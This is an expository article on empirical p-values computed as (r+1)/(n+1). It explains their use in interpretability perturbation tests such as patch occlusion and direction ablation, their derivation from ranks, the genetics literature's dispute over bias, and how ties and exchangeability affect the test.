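# Empirical p-values from random perturbations: the (r+1)/(n+1) formula and tests of changes in model output

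## What the test asks and how it is computed

An empirical p-value from random perturbations measures how unusual a change in a model's output is compared with the changes that random alterations of the same kind produce. Researchers use it in interpretability, the study of how machine-learning models arrive at their outputs. They alter a chosen part of an input or a model, measure how much the output changes, and repeat this with n random alterations. If r of the random alterations change the output at least as much as the chosen one does, the p-value is (r+1)/(n+1).

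Take an image classifier, a model that gives each label on a fixed list a probability. For a certain photograph it gives "dog" a probability of 0.92. A researcher suspects that the classifier relies on the dog's snout, blanks out a square patch over it and runs the classifier again. The probability falls to 0.61, a drop of 0.31. The researcher then goes back to the original photograph and blanks out 99 other patches of the same size, one at a time, each in a randomly chosen place. Two of them lower the probability by 0.31 or more, so n = 99, r = 2 and

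p = (2 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.03.

The raw proportion r/n is 2/99, or about 0.0202. The formula (r+1)/(n+1) instead gives 3/100, or 0.03, because it counts the snout patch itself, which ranks third among the 100 patches.

### Why the fall of 0.31 means little by itself

Even a large drop in a classifier's confidence, such as from 0.92 to 0.61, may occur simply because the picture has been damaged, regardless of where. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small patches of photographs and fed the results to a ResNet-50, a widely used image network. Its predictions changed quickly even when they removed the least relevant patches first. The network classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches they had hidden, and over the whole data set its predictions drifted towards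 a few classes such as maze and carton. It seemed to be reacting to the pattern of black squares. They also hid the regions that four explanations of the network's predictions ranked as most important. One of the four was a random ranking, and hiding regions in that order changed the predictions about as quickly as using the other rankings.

They found much less of this in a vision transformer, a network that takes in an image as a set of separate patches, when they dropped the unwanted patches instead of painting them black. Using a vision transformer does not solve the problem by itself, though. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) painted patches black for a vision transformer trained to read brain scans, and its answer changed from "tumor" to "healthy" while the tumour was still visible. The errors tended towards "healthy"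 even when the masks avoided the central patches most likely to contain the tumour. Knowing only that hiding a given patch had lowered the probability of "tumor" would therefore have revealed very little about that patch.

Random patches supply the missing comparison because they also damage the photograph, so their results include any drop in probability caused by damage alone. If 40 of the 99 random patches had lowered the probability of "dog" by 0.31 or more, p would have been 41/100, and the researcher would have had no grounds for singling out the snout.

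### The vocabulary

The snout patch is the *target perturbation* and the other 99 are *random perturbations*, which some authors call non-specific. The *reference distribution* is the rule for drawing the random perturbations, which here is "a square of this size, anywhere in the photograph with equal probability". The *test statistic* is the number that measures the change in the output, which here is the fall in the probability of "dog".

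The *null hypothesis*, which the researcher would like to rule out, is that the snout patch behaves like one more draw from the reference distribution. This is weaker than saying that the patch has no effect. Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2019) point out in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* that any change to a neural network's input will change its output numerically, so a null hypothesis of no effect would always be false and rejecting it would be uninformative. *Null importance* (2026) makes a similar distinction in biology, where a model can learn how perturbed cells differ from untouched ones without learning the response to any particular gene.

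The *p-value* is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. If the snout were another random location, its patch would rank third or higher among 100 about three times in 100. Because this calculation assumes the null hypothesis, 0.03 is not the probability that the hypothesis is true. It also does not measure the size of the effect, since a target patch that lowered the model's output probability by 0.05 would also get 0.03 if only two random patches lowered it by at least that much.

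Before running the test, the researcher picks a *significance level*, written α and often set at 0.05, and rejects the null hypothesis if p is at or below it. The snout patch result is significant at 0.05 but not at 0.01. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a type I error, and the *type I error rate* is the probability of making one. Abrams, Kleinman and Kulldorff (2010), in *Gumbel based p-value approximations for spatial scan statistics*, give an example from disease surveillance. A health office that tests for clusters of illness every day at α = 0.05 can expect a false alarm every 20 days, and would need α = 1/365 to expect one a year. These false alarm rates can be relied on only if the p-value is *valid*, meaning that when the null hypothesis is true, it falls at or below any level α with probability at most α. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*,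 call this a p-value in the weak sense.

All of these quantities depend on the reference distribution. In *Tell Me Something I Don't Know*, Hanhijärvi, Ojala and colleagues (2009) tested whether the rows of a small table of zeros and ones fell into two clusters. Against random tables with the same row and column totals, p was 0.011. Against random tables that also preserved how often two particular combinations of columns occurred, p was 0.096. Only the null hypothesis changed between the two tests, while the data and the statistic stayed the same. For a patch, the reference distribution depends on where the random squares may land and what fills them.

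### The procedure

1. Fix the target perturbation, including what replaces the original pixels (black, grey, a blurred copy).
2. Fix the test statistic and its direction, so that larger values mean a stronger effect of the kind under study.
3. Run the model on the unaltered input and on the input with the target perturbation, and compute the statistic t from the two outputs.
4. Draw n random perturbations from the reference distribution. Apply each to a fresh copy of the unaltered input and compute its statistic, which gives t₁, …, tₙ.
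5. Count r, the number of random perturbations whose statistic is at least t. Ties count.
6. Compute p = (r+1)/(n+1) and compare it with α.

The dog example takes 101 runs of the classifier, with no retraining: one on the untouched photograph, one with the snout hidden and 99 with random patches hidden.

Which results count as extreme depends on the direction chosen in the second step. If only falls in probability matter, the researcher uses a one-sided statistic, and a patch that raises the probability of "dog" does not count as extreme. If changes in either direction matter, the researcher can use the absolute change. Both statistics give the same p-value here, because the probability starts at 0.92 and no random patch could raise it by 0.31. The p-values might differ if the probability started at 0.5, where a rise that large is possible.

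Burns and colleagues published a similar procedure, the Interpretability Randomization Test, which uses the same add-one formula but keeps the location fixed and varies the content. For a given region, they draw many plausible replacements from a model of what could have been there, then count how often the replaced image yields a statistic at least as large as the original image does. The null hypothesis is then that the region's original content is like other content that could fill it, rather than that the region is like other regions.

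### What to measure, and where to intervene

A researcher can also record outputs other than probability. One is the *logit*, the raw score a classifier computes for each label before the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, which are positive and sum to one. Another is the *loss*, the penalty used in training, commonly −ln of the probability given to the correct label. A third is whether the top label has changed.

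On a single photograph of a dog, probability and loss always give the same p-value, because every patch starts from the same probability of 0.92, the test uses only the order of the results, and taking a logarithm preserves order. Averaged over many photographs, they can disagree, since the loss rises as much when the probability drops from 0.02 to 0.01 as when it drops from 0.9 to 0.45. The logit can disagree even on one photograph, because a patch that lowers every label's logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged. Whether the top label changes is the least sensitive of these measures. The snout patch leaves "dog" as the top label at 0.61, so it would score zero, all 99 random patches would score at least zero, and p would be 1. Counting changed labels makes more sense over a set of inputs, as in *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), which compares the labels of 50 test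 items with and without an intervention.

In language models, results can depend on whether a change is measured in logits or probabilities. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports an experiment on factual recall in GPT-2 XL in which the last token of a sentence's subject stood out by a factor of 4.33 in probability but only 1.22 in logit difference, the gap between two answers' logits. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) gives reasons for using each measure. Logits show when a component pushes an answer down, an effect that softmax can hide by squeezing low scores towards zero. Probabilities compare an answer with the rest of the vocabulary, so they distinguish a change specific to that answer from a general drift.

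The intervention can also be made inside the model rather than on its input. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. *Ablation* means removing or overwriting some of these activations to see what changes, although Sridhar and colleagues also use the word for masking inputs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes zero ablation, which replaces the chosen activations with zeros, and mean ablation, which replaces them with their average over a data set. Heimersheim and Nanda find the mean slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. Their guide is mainly about activation patching, which replaces activations with ones saved from a run on a different input.

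Many researchers ablate a direction instead of individual activations. If h is the list of activations and ŵ a direction of length one, *Refit the Probe* (2026) replaces h with

h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ,

where h · ŵ is how far h extends along ŵ. The subtraction leaves nothing along that direction and everything else intact. The target is a direction found by a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations; the statistic is the drop in accuracy; and 500 random directions play the part of the random patches. *H-Probes* (2026) describes the removal of several directions at once, with random sets of equal size as one of the controls and two measures of the damage: the accuracy of newly generated answers, and how far the logits move when the model has to follow the correct answer.

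Researchers sometimes make the comparison without computing a p-value. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) studies a direction associated with a model declining to answer, and uses random directions as a control to test whether any perturbation of similar magnitude would have the same effect. The random directions produced no clear systematic change as the intervention grew stronger, but the control used only one generation run.

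### Label permutation, a different test with the same formula

*Refit the Probe* calls its result an "empirical permutation p-value", although drawing random directions permutes nothing. The name belongs to an older test, the label-permutation test described in *Beyond Perfect Scores* (2026), which checks whether a data set links pictures to labels. The researcher repeatedly shuffles the labels, so that a picture of a cat may be labeled "dog", and trains and scores a new classifier after each shuffle. If the classifier trained on the true labels does no better than those trained on shuffled labels, the researcher has found no evidence of a link. The patch test keeps the labels and the classifier fixed and tests one patch.

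A variant that needs less computation keeps the trained classifier and shuffles only the labels of the test set. *MegNIST, A Benchmark for Non-Invasive Inner Speech Decoding* (2026) applies it to a classifier that guesses digits from brain recordings. The classifier was right 22.6% of the time, compared with 10% expected by chance. None of 100,000 shuffles did as well, so the add-one formula gives a p-value of 1/100,001. This is strong evidence that the recordings carry information about the digits, but it doesn't show which part of a recording the classifier used.

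Some studies need both kinds of control. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) tests a direction in a model's activations that was fitted to annotated scores. This direction accounted for more of the variation in the activations than any of 500 random directions did. Random directions don't show what the fitting procedure produces when the annotations mean nothing, so a second control fitted a new direction to shuffled scores. Removing this new direction left a probe's performance largely unchanged.

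Researchers can also randomize the model itself. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compared probes on BERT, a language model, with probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than chance at every layer of the trained model, but the add-one test did not distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer.

The formula is much older than neural networks. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, credit Fisher (1935) with the permutation test, in which he assumed that the statistician would work through every possible rearrangement of the data. Ten observations can be split into two groups of five in 252 ways, and larger samples soon have too many rearrangements to work through. Dwass (1957) examined the use of a random subset of them. Barnard (1963), in a published comment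 on another statistician's paper, seems to have been the first to suggest Monte Carlo tests, which compare the observed statistic with statistics simulated under the null hypothesis. These credits are not quite settled. Hemerik (2023), in *On the term "randomization test"*, notes that Eden and Yates were shuffling data at random in 1933, and Abrams and colleagues trace the Monte Carlo method to Dwass. The patch test is closer to Barnard's idea than to Fisher's. Hemerik and Goeman describe Monte Carlo samples as independent draws from the null distribution, whereas a permutation test uses rearrangements of a single data set. A researcher with a photograph and a classifier can draw as many new random patches as computing time allows.

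## Why one is added to both counts

A finite sample of random patches only roughly approximates what random patches do in general. Adding one to both counts, as in (r+1)/(n+1), allows for that imprecision. In the dog example, it changes 2/99 to 3/100. A short calculation about ranks produces the formula exactly, including the ones, so they are not an arbitrary correction to keep the p-value above zero, for which adding a half or a tenth would work just as well. A longer calculation with a different starting point gives the same formula and also shows what goes wrong with r/n.

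### Counting ranks

Suppose that the null hypothesis is true and the snout patch is another draw from the reference distribution. The 100 falls in probability, one from the snout patch and 99 from the random patches, are then *exchangeable*, which means that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Suppose also that no two falls are equal. If the researcher sorts the patches from the largest fall to the smallest, the snout patch has a probability of 1/100 of taking any given place, or 1/(n+1) for n random patches.

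Suppose there are two random patches, and the falls for the target and these patches are 0.40, 0.20 and 0.05 in some order. There are six possible orders. In two of them the target gets 0.40 and r = 0, in two it gets 0.20 and r = 1, and in two it gets 0.05 and r = 2. Each value of r has a probability of 1/3.

Since r counts the random patches that match or beat the target, it is always one less than the target's place in the order. It therefore takes each of the values 0, 1, …, n with probability 1/(n+1), and for any observed count b

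P(r ≤ b) = (b + 1)/(n + 1).

The numerator is b + 1 because there are b + 1 whole numbers from 0 to b. The probability that r is at most b is the p-value, since a smaller r is a more extreme result. Phipson and Smyth describe this as a change of test statistic. Once the researcher has drawn the random patches, the test statistic is r rather than the fall of 0.31. The fall affects the p-value only through its rank among the falls from the random patches.

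Abrams and colleagues write the same p-value as the target's rank divided by 1 + n, a form in which neither added one looks like a correction. The argument requires no assumption about the shape of the reference distribution, and it is exact for any number of random patches. It does require exchangeability, which can fail, and ties and draws that can repeat need some care.

### Averaging over an unknown probability

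The second derivation, from Phipson and Smyth, starts with u, the probability that a single random patch lowers the probability of "dog" at least as much as the snout patch did. A researcher with unlimited computing time would report u. In practice, the researcher knows only that r of n random patches lowered the probability of "dog" by at least that much.

For a given u, each random patch has a chance u of matching the target. If the patches are independent draws, r follows a binomial distribution, the same one that gives the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability u:

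P(r = b, given u) = C(n, b) uᵇ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ᵇ,

where C(n, b) = n!/(b!(n − b)!) is the number of ways to choose b patches out of n.

The value of u depends on the target, so under the null hypothesis u is random. If the statistic varies continuously, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, because a draw from the reference distribution has a 5% chance of landing in the top 5%, a 30% chance of landing in the top 30%, and so on for every percentage.

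To find how r behaves when u is unknown, average the binomial probability over all values of u:

P(r = b) = ∫₀¹ C(n, b) uᵇ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ᵇ du.

The integral of uᵇ(1 − u)ⁿ⁻ᵇ from 0 to 1 is b!(n − b)!/(n + 1)!, a standard result. Multiplying it by n!/(b!(n − b)!) cancels the factors that involve b and leaves n!/(n + 1)! = 1/(n + 1). So every count from 0 to n is equally likely, as in the argument from ranks. With two random patches, the three integrands are (1 − u)², 2u(1 − u) and u², and each integrates to 1/3.

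This derivation needs more assumptions than the first, because the draws must be independent and the statistic continuous. But it explicitly separates out u, the quantity that r/n estimates, and most of the later argument over the formula was about u.

### How often the raw proportion rejects a true null hypothesis

Under the null hypothesis, all n + 1 possible values of r are equally likely, so the type I error rate of any rule is the number of values that lead to rejection, divided by n + 1.

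A researcher who uses the raw proportion rejects when r/n ≤ α, that is, when r is at most nα. The values that qualify are 0, 1, and so on up to ⌊nα⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. There are ⌊nα⌋ + 1 of them, so the error rate is

(⌊nα⌋ + 1)/(n + 1).

With the add-one p-value, the researcher rejects when r + 1 is at most α(n + 1). This holds for ⌊α(n + 1)⌋ values of r, and the error rate is ⌊α(n + 1)⌋/(n + 1). Rounding down can only lower the rate, so it never exceeds α, and the p-value is valid. When α(n + 1) is a whole number, the rate equals α exactly. For α = 0.05, Abrams and colleagues list 19, 99, 999 and 9,999 as numbers of random draws with this property.

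| n | α | Reject under r/n when | Error rate | Reject under (r+1)/(n+1) when | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.05 | r ≤ 4 | 5/100 = 0.05 | r ≤ 4 | 5/100 = 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.05 | r ≤ 5 | 6/101 ≈ 0.059 | r ≤ 4 | 5/101 ≈ 0.0495 |
| 99 | 0.001 | r = 0 | 1/100 = 0.01 | never | 0 |

With 99 random patches and a level of 0.05, the researcher rejects when r is 4 or less under either formula, although the reported p-values differ. With 100 patches, the researcher who uses the raw proportion r/n also rejects at r = 5, because 5/100 is exactly 0.05. The false-positive rate is then nearly a fifth higher than intended. The two formulas never disagree about more than one value of r, so using the raw proportion instead of (r+1)/(n+1) raises the false-positive rate by at most 1/(n+1).

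That matters most when α is small. In the last row of the table, a researcher who requires p ≤ 0.001 rejects one in 100 true null hypotheses, ten times the intended rate. Lowering α further would not reduce this rate, because r = 0 gives p = 0, which passes every threshold, and this happens with probability 1/(n+1). Phipson and Smyth plot the error rate of the raw proportion for 20 random draws. It is above α over most of the range of α below 0.5, and at α = 0.05 it is 2/21, or about 0.095. The error rate is below α at most levels close to 1, which nobody uses for testing.

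The estimate r/n is right on average, but a test based on it rejects too often. Take n = 100 and α = 0.05 again, and consider a target with u = 0.07. The researcher would not reject with unlimited draws, but with 100 draws there is a 29% chance that five or fewer random patches match the target, which leads the researcher to reject. For a target with u = 0.03, which should be rejected, there is an 8% chance that six or more patches match and the researcher fails to reject. Both targets lie 0.02 from the threshold, but the error that produces a false alarm is more than three times as likely as the error that prevents one. Averaged over all values of u, errors that produce false alarms are more common than errors that prevent them, so the false-alarm rate rises from 0.05 to 0.059.

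### A million simulated tests

Geneticists argued about whether to add one in 2002 and 2003, in the letters of the *American Journal of Human Genetics*. They relied heavily on p-values from simulation and usually reported r/n. In *A Note on the Calculation of Empirical P Values*, North, Curtis and Sham (2002) objected that this was not strictly correct. If 5 of 500 simulated statistics are at least as large as the observed one, the p-value should be 6/501, or about 0.012, not 0.01. If none is, it should be 1/501, or about 0.002, not zero.

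A simulation of a million tests in which the null hypothesis was true supports adding one to both counts. Each test used 500 random draws and a significance level of 0.01, so a correct procedure should reject about 10,000 times. Using the raw proportion, r/n, led to 12,103 rejections, while using (r+1)/(n+1) led to 10,106.

The formulas above predict both counts. Under r/n, the researcher rejects when r is from 0 to 5, a rate of 6/501, or 11,976 rejections in a million. Under the add-one form, the researcher rejects when r is from 0 to 4, a rate of 5/501, or 9,980 rejections in a million. The observed counts are higher by 127 and 126, but such counts vary by about 100 from one run of a million to the next. The observed 10,106 is therefore no evidence against the add-one form, even though it is above 10,000.

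North and colleagues may have applied both formulas to the same million tests, which would explain why the two excesses are almost equal. The formulas disagree only when r is exactly 5, so the difference between the counts, 12,103 − 10,106 = 1,997, would be the number of tests in which that happened. The theory predicts 1,000,000/501, or about 1,996.

The derivations made the result of a simulation like this almost certain. The simulation was useful because it persuaded readers who prefer not to work through integrals, and because it showed how large the problem is. With 500 draws, a fairly ordinary number, and a significance level of 0.01, the raw proportion r/n produces about a fifth more false alarms than it should.

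### The dispute over the word "unbiased"

North and colleagues had called (r+1)/(n+1) an unbiased estimate of the p-value. An estimate is unbiased if its average over repeated samples equals the quantity it estimates. In 2003 the population geneticist Warren Ewens, and separately the biostatisticians Karl Broman and Brian Caffo, replied that r/n is unbiased but (r+1)/(n+1) is not.

They were right, as a few lines of algebra confirm. Hold the target fixed, so that u is a fixed number. On average nu of the n random patches match the target, so r/n averages u. The average of the add-one form is

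(nu + 1)/(n + 1),

and subtracting u from this gives the bias:

(nu + 1 − nu − u)/(n + 1) = (1 − u)/(n + 1).

The bias is positive for every u below 1 and shrinks as n grows. For a target with u = 0.02 and 99 random patches, the bias is 0.98/100, so the add-one p-value averages 0.0298, about 1.5 times the true tail probability. Brainder's *Biased, as it should be*, a blog post on permutation tests, gives the same average and notes that the bias is largest when n is small and the tail probability is low.

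North, Curtis and Sham (2003) answered in a second letter, also called *A Note on the Calculation of Empirical P Values*. They withdrew the word "unbiased", which they called mistaken terminology, and noted that their first letter had acknowledged a slight bias. They had meant that the add-one form gives the correct type I error rate, and they defended that claim with the argument from ranks, in which each value of r has probability 1/(n+1) under the null hypothesis.

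Both sides could be right, because they had different repetitions in mind. Ewens, Broman and Caffo considered a researcher who keeps the same snout patch and repeatedly draws 99 new random patches. On average, the raw proportion then equals the true tail probability for that patch. North and colleagues also let the target vary, as it does when many researchers test many patches, none of which is special. The type I error rate is the proportion of those researchers who announce a discovery, and only the add-one form keeps it at or below α.

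Broman and Caffo defended judging an estimated p-value with the observed data held fixed, on the ground that statisticians widely accept this practice. They also recommended reporting a binomial confidence interval to show how precise the estimate is. For the snout patch, 2 matches in 99 give a 95% interval for u of about 0.002 to 0.07. So u, the tail probability that unlimited draws would give, might be above 0.05 even though the add-one p-value of 0.03 is significant at that level. Both can be true because the test limits the rate of false alarms over many uses, without guaranteeing that each p-value falls on the same side of 0.05 as u.

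The raw proportion is also the better estimate of u when u is small. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions*, a paper on computer-predicted protein structures, derives the variance of the add-one form, which it calls the classical permutation p-value, as nu(1 − u)/(n + 1)². This is slightly less than the variance of r/n, which is u(1 − u)/n, but for small u the reduction doesn't offset the bias. With u = 0.03 and n = 99, the square root of the average squared error is about 0.017 for the raw proportion and 0.020 for the add-one form. It is therefore better to report r/n with its interval when estimating how rare a fall of 0.31 is among random patches, but a comparison with α requires (r+1)/(n+1).

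Ewens also objected to the suggestion that an observed r/n of zero implies a type I error rate of zero. He wrote that researchers set that rate in advance and that nothing they later observe changes it. He is right about what the term means, but this doesn't justify using the raw proportion. A researcher may set α at 0.01 and still run a procedure whose actual error rate is 0.012, as the million simulated tests had shown.

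Phipson and Smyth, writing seven years after this exchange, give priority to the error rate. They argue that a p-value is a probability to calculate, and that the problem comes from treating it as an unknown quantity to estimate. Fisher, Dwass and Barnard had each given an expression for the exact p-value, but none of these was practical to compute at the time. By the time computers could have handled them, the bootstrap, a family of methods that estimate how a statistic varies by resampling the data, had become popular. Phipson and Smyth think its popularity led researchers to see permutation p-values as estimates too. Several textbooks recommended r/n.

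### Whether the target belongs among the random patches

Another objection is to pooling the snout patch with the 99 random ones. According to Brainder, Pesarin and Salmaso (2010) hold that this is legitimate only if the null hypothesis is true. If the snout matters, its statistic comes from a different distribution and does not belong in a sample meant to represent the random patches. Pesarin and Salmaso add that under the null hypothesis all arrangements of the data are equally probable, so there is no reason to guarantee that the observed one is included.

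The first half of this is true, but validity depends only on what happens when the null hypothesis is true, and pooling is legitimate then. When the null hypothesis is false, a false alarm is impossible, and the remaining concern is that counting the target might make p too large and hide a real effect.

Suppose the snout matters enough that only 4% of random patches match it, and the researcher tests at 0.05. With 99 random patches, both formulas reject when r is at most 4, so they have the same *power* (the probability of detecting an effect that exists), 64%. With 100 random patches, the raw proportion has 79% power and the add-one form has 63%. The raw proportion gains this power by also rejecting at r = 5, which raises its error rate to 0.059. A researcher who accepts that error rate can use the add-one form with α = 0.06. The test then rejects for the same values of r and has the same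 79% power, and its error rate is below the stated α.

The second half of the objection is a better argument for pooling than against it. If the target is on an equal footing with the random patches under the null hypothesis, it should count once, like each of them. The formula (r+1)/(n+1) does this, whereas the raw proportion treats the target as special by leaving it out.

A reader of the blog Brainder commented that n + 1 was always the right denominator, because the original data are one of the possible rearrangements. The blog's author replied that a random sample of rearrangements need not include the original, and that researchers choose to add it, though in practice they must. The argument from ranks doesn't require settling this disagreement. The formula holds as long as the snout patch would be exchangeable with the 99 random squares if the null hypothesis were true, even if none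 of the squares lands on the snout.

The objection does hold when a researcher wants to describe what random patches do, by giving the average fall in probability they cause or drawing a histogram. The researcher should then leave out the snout patch, because it was not drawn at random and would distort the description.

### What goes wrong with zeros

The raw proportion is zero whenever no random patch matches the target. A p-value of zero would mean that the result could not have occurred under the null hypothesis, which a few random patches can never establish. Even if the target is no different from a random patch, it beats a single random patch half the time, and the researcher then reports p = 0. With nine random patches this happens once in 10 tests, and with 99 once in 100. Brainder points out the perverse consequence that using fewer random patches makes the strongest possible result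 more likely.

Hemerik and Goeman call the use of r/n as a p-value "very dangerous" for this reason. A p-value must be valid at every significance level, but r/n falls at or below every level with probability at least 1/(n+1), so it is invalid at all levels smaller than that. More random draws lower this threshold but don't remove it. Writing "p < 0.001" in place of zero doesn't solve the problem either. If none of 99 random patches matches the target, that claim understates the p-value by at least a factor of ten, because an unremarkable target would do as well once in 100 tests.

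Trying every possible patch shows the same thing. A square patch 56 pixels wide fits into a photograph 224 pixels wide and high in 169 × 169 = 28,561 positions. If the researcher tried them all, one would be the snout's own position, so the proportion of positions that lower the probability of "dog" at least as much as the snout does would be at least 1/28,561. Phipson and Smyth make this point about permutations, arguing that if the full list can never give zero, it makes no sense for a small sample from the list to do so.

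The difference between 0 and 0.01 matters much more when a researcher runs thousands of tests and looks for the smallest p-values than in a single test, where it may not change the conclusion. In Phipson and Smyth's genetics example, a study measures the activity of 30,000 genes in two groups of people and tests each gene for a difference between the groups. For each gene, the researcher shuffles the group labels 1,000 times and counts how often the shuffled data show a difference at least as large as the real data do. If no gene differs between the groups, each gene still has a probability of 1/1,001 of showing a larger difference in the real data than in any of its shuffles. Since 30,000/1,001 is about 30, a researcher who reports r/n gets about 30 genes with a p-value of exactly zero.

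Corrections for multiple testing, which demand stronger evidence as the number of tests rises, cannot remove these genes. The simplest correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, and 30,000 times zero is zero. The 30 genes stay significant under any such correction and at any level, so the study's most convincing findings are all false. With the add-one form, the same genes get p-values of 1/1,001, the multiplication gives about 30, and none of them comes anywhere near significance. (Neither would a gene that truly differed, which is a reason to draw many more than 1,000 shuffles in a study of this size.)

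Understated p-values can cause false alarms even when they aren't exactly zero. Phipson and Smyth also consider 50,000 tests in which each p-value is too small by just 1/50,000. To keep the chance of even one false alarm at 5% with the simplest correction, a result is significant only if its p-value is at most 0.05/50,000, or one in a million. The error of 1/50,000 is 20 times that threshold, so a result is now called significant whenever its correct p-value is at most 21 in a million. If the tests are independent and every null hypothesis is true, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 65%. Very small p-values therefore need a small relative error, and reporting zero instead of 1/1,001 is a relative error of 100%.

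Interpretability researchers can have the same problem with far fewer than 30,000 hypotheses. Suppose someone tests one suspicious patch in each of 1,000 photographs, comparing it with 99 random patches in the same photograph. Even if none of the suspicious patches matters more than a random one, about ten of them will have a larger effect than all 99 of their random patches. With r/n, those ten would get p-values of zero and go to the top of the list.

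## When the p-value can be trusted

The argument from ranks depends on the target perturbation being exchangeable with the random ones under the null hypothesis. For the dog photograph, the exact null hypothesis is that the snout patch's position is one more independent draw from the reference distribution used to place the other 99 squares. Howes (2023), in *Markov chain Monte Carlo Significance tests*, writes the general null hypothesis as X₀ ~ π, meaning that the observed item X₀ comes from a fully specified distribution π.

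### What is random

Taken literally, this hypothesis is false before anyone runs the classifier, because the researcher chose to put the patch on the snout. The measurement isn't random either, since the same classifier, photograph and patch give a fall of 0.31 every time. Only the positions of the 99 random squares vary between runs of the experiment.

If only the random patches vary, the target patch has a fixed tail probability u, and the chance of rejection at a given α depends only on u and n. If 3% of squares lower the probability of "dog" by 0.31 or more, a test at α = 0.05 with 99 random patches rejects 82% of the time. Whether that 82% is a rate of false alarms or of correct detections depends on how the target patch was chosen. The type I error rate is an average over targets, so the null hypothesis must be a claim about the process that picks them, namely that it favours influential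 patches no more than a random draw would.

The null hypothesis that the researcher's patch is like a square placed at random anywhere in the photograph can be false even when the researcher's theory is wrong. For example, a researcher might think a classifier recognizes dogs by their snouts when it actually relies on fur. Because many random squares land on the grass, a patch on the snout will change the output more than most of them, but so will a patch on an ear or a paw. The researcher would be right to reject the null hypothesis, but the result wouldn't support a conclusion about snouts. Using random squares that also cover the dog would address this problem.

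In some experiments, the design supplies the randomness. Hemerik and Goeman (2019), in *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea*, revisit Fisher's experiment with a lady who could supposedly taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. The experimenter prepares eight cups, four of each kind, and serves them in random order, and the lady picks out the four with the milk first. There are 70 ways to pick four cups from eight, so if she cannot taste the difference, her chance of getting all four right is 1/70. This holds even if she has a favourite pattern, because the experimenter chose the order at random. According to *What is a randomization test?* (2022), many statisticians reserve the term "randomization test" for tests like this one, which rest on random assignment and need no assumption of exchangeability.

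The patch test has only part of this protection, because the researcher randomizes the controls but not the target. The design therefore doesn't guarantee that the snout patch behaves like a random draw when the theory about snouts is wrong. Exchangeability remains an assumption about how the researcher chose the target.

### An error guarantee or a percentile

A researcher who doubts the assumption can still use the result descriptively, to say that roughly 2% of the squares of this size in this photograph do as much damage as the one on the snout. This requires the 99 random squares to be drawn from the reference distribution. The square on the snout can be chosen by any method, including a long search for the most damaging patch.

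Howes calls the error guarantee *validity* and distinguishes it from *consistency*. Consistency requires the p-value for any fixed target to converge to that target's tail probability as the number of draws grows. Independent draws from the reference distribution give both properties, but some of the sampling schemes below give only one.

When somebody picked the target by hand or fitted it to data, reporting its percentile is usually safer than claiming a false alarm rate of at most 5%. A statement such as "this direction does more damage than 99% of random directions" can be true and useful even if nobody can say how they would have chosen the target had the theory been wrong. The false alarm claim requires that explanation.

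The null hypothesis must also be specific enough to sample from. The hypothesis "the target is a random square of some size" is composite, meaning that it covers many distributions, one for each rule for picking the size. Howes describes two general ways to handle such cases. One is to condition on the unspecified quantity, which here means giving every random square the target's size. The other is to compute a p-value for each distribution the hypothesis allows and report the largest, which is valid but takes more computation and may have little power.

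### Ties

Two patches sometimes have exactly the same effect. The procedure counts these ties against the target, which keeps the p-value valid but makes it *conservative*, meaning that the test rejects true null hypotheses less often than α allows.

The loss is worst when the statistic only records whether the top label changed. Suppose that 3% of random squares change it. A target that doesn't change the label gets p = 1, as the snout patch would. If the target does change the label, r is the number of random squares that also change it, about 3 in 99, so p is about 0.04. The researcher rejects at 0.05 only if the target changes the label and at most four random squares do too. Under the null hypothesis, this has probability 0.03 × 0.82, or about 0.025, which is half the permitted rate. In a photograph where 20% of random squares change the label, p will be close to 0.2 even for the most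 important patch, so the researcher will almost never reject.

Counting only the random squares with a strictly larger effect would be much worse. If no square changed the label in a photograph, r would be 0 and the target would get p = 0.01 despite having no effect.

Hemerik and Goeman give a p-value that breaks ties at random. Let s be the number of random perturbations with a strictly larger statistic than the target, e the number with an equal one, and v a random number between 0 and 1. Then

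p′ = (s + v(e + 1))/(n + 1).

Setting v = 1 gives the add-one p-value. If the target and three of 99 random squares change the label, s = 0 and e = 3, so p′ lies between 0 and 0.04. Under the null hypothesis p′ is exactly uniform, so the test's false positive rate equals the chosen significance level. Hemerik and Goeman don't object to the extra randomness, since the test already depends on random draws, but they accept that it makes the result harder to reproduce. Recording the fall in probability instead of the label is simpler and removes nearly all the ties.

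### Small pools and repeated draws

Random squares drawn with replacement may repeat a position or land exactly on the snout patch. A square that covers exactly the same patch always counts towards r, so the add-one p-value is slightly too large.

Phipson and Smyth derive the exact value. Suppose the pool contains N distinct perturbations, including the target, and no two have the same effect. Under the null hypothesis, the target is equally likely to have any rank k from 1 to N. If it has rank k, then k members of the pool match or beat it (counting itself), and each random draw does so with probability k/N. Averaging over the ranks gives

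pₑ = (1/N) × [F(r; n, 1/N) + F(r; n, 2/N) + … + F(r; n, N/N)],

where F(r; n, k/N) is the probability of at most r successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability k/N. Unless r is very small, the add-one p-value exceeds this by about 1/(2N).

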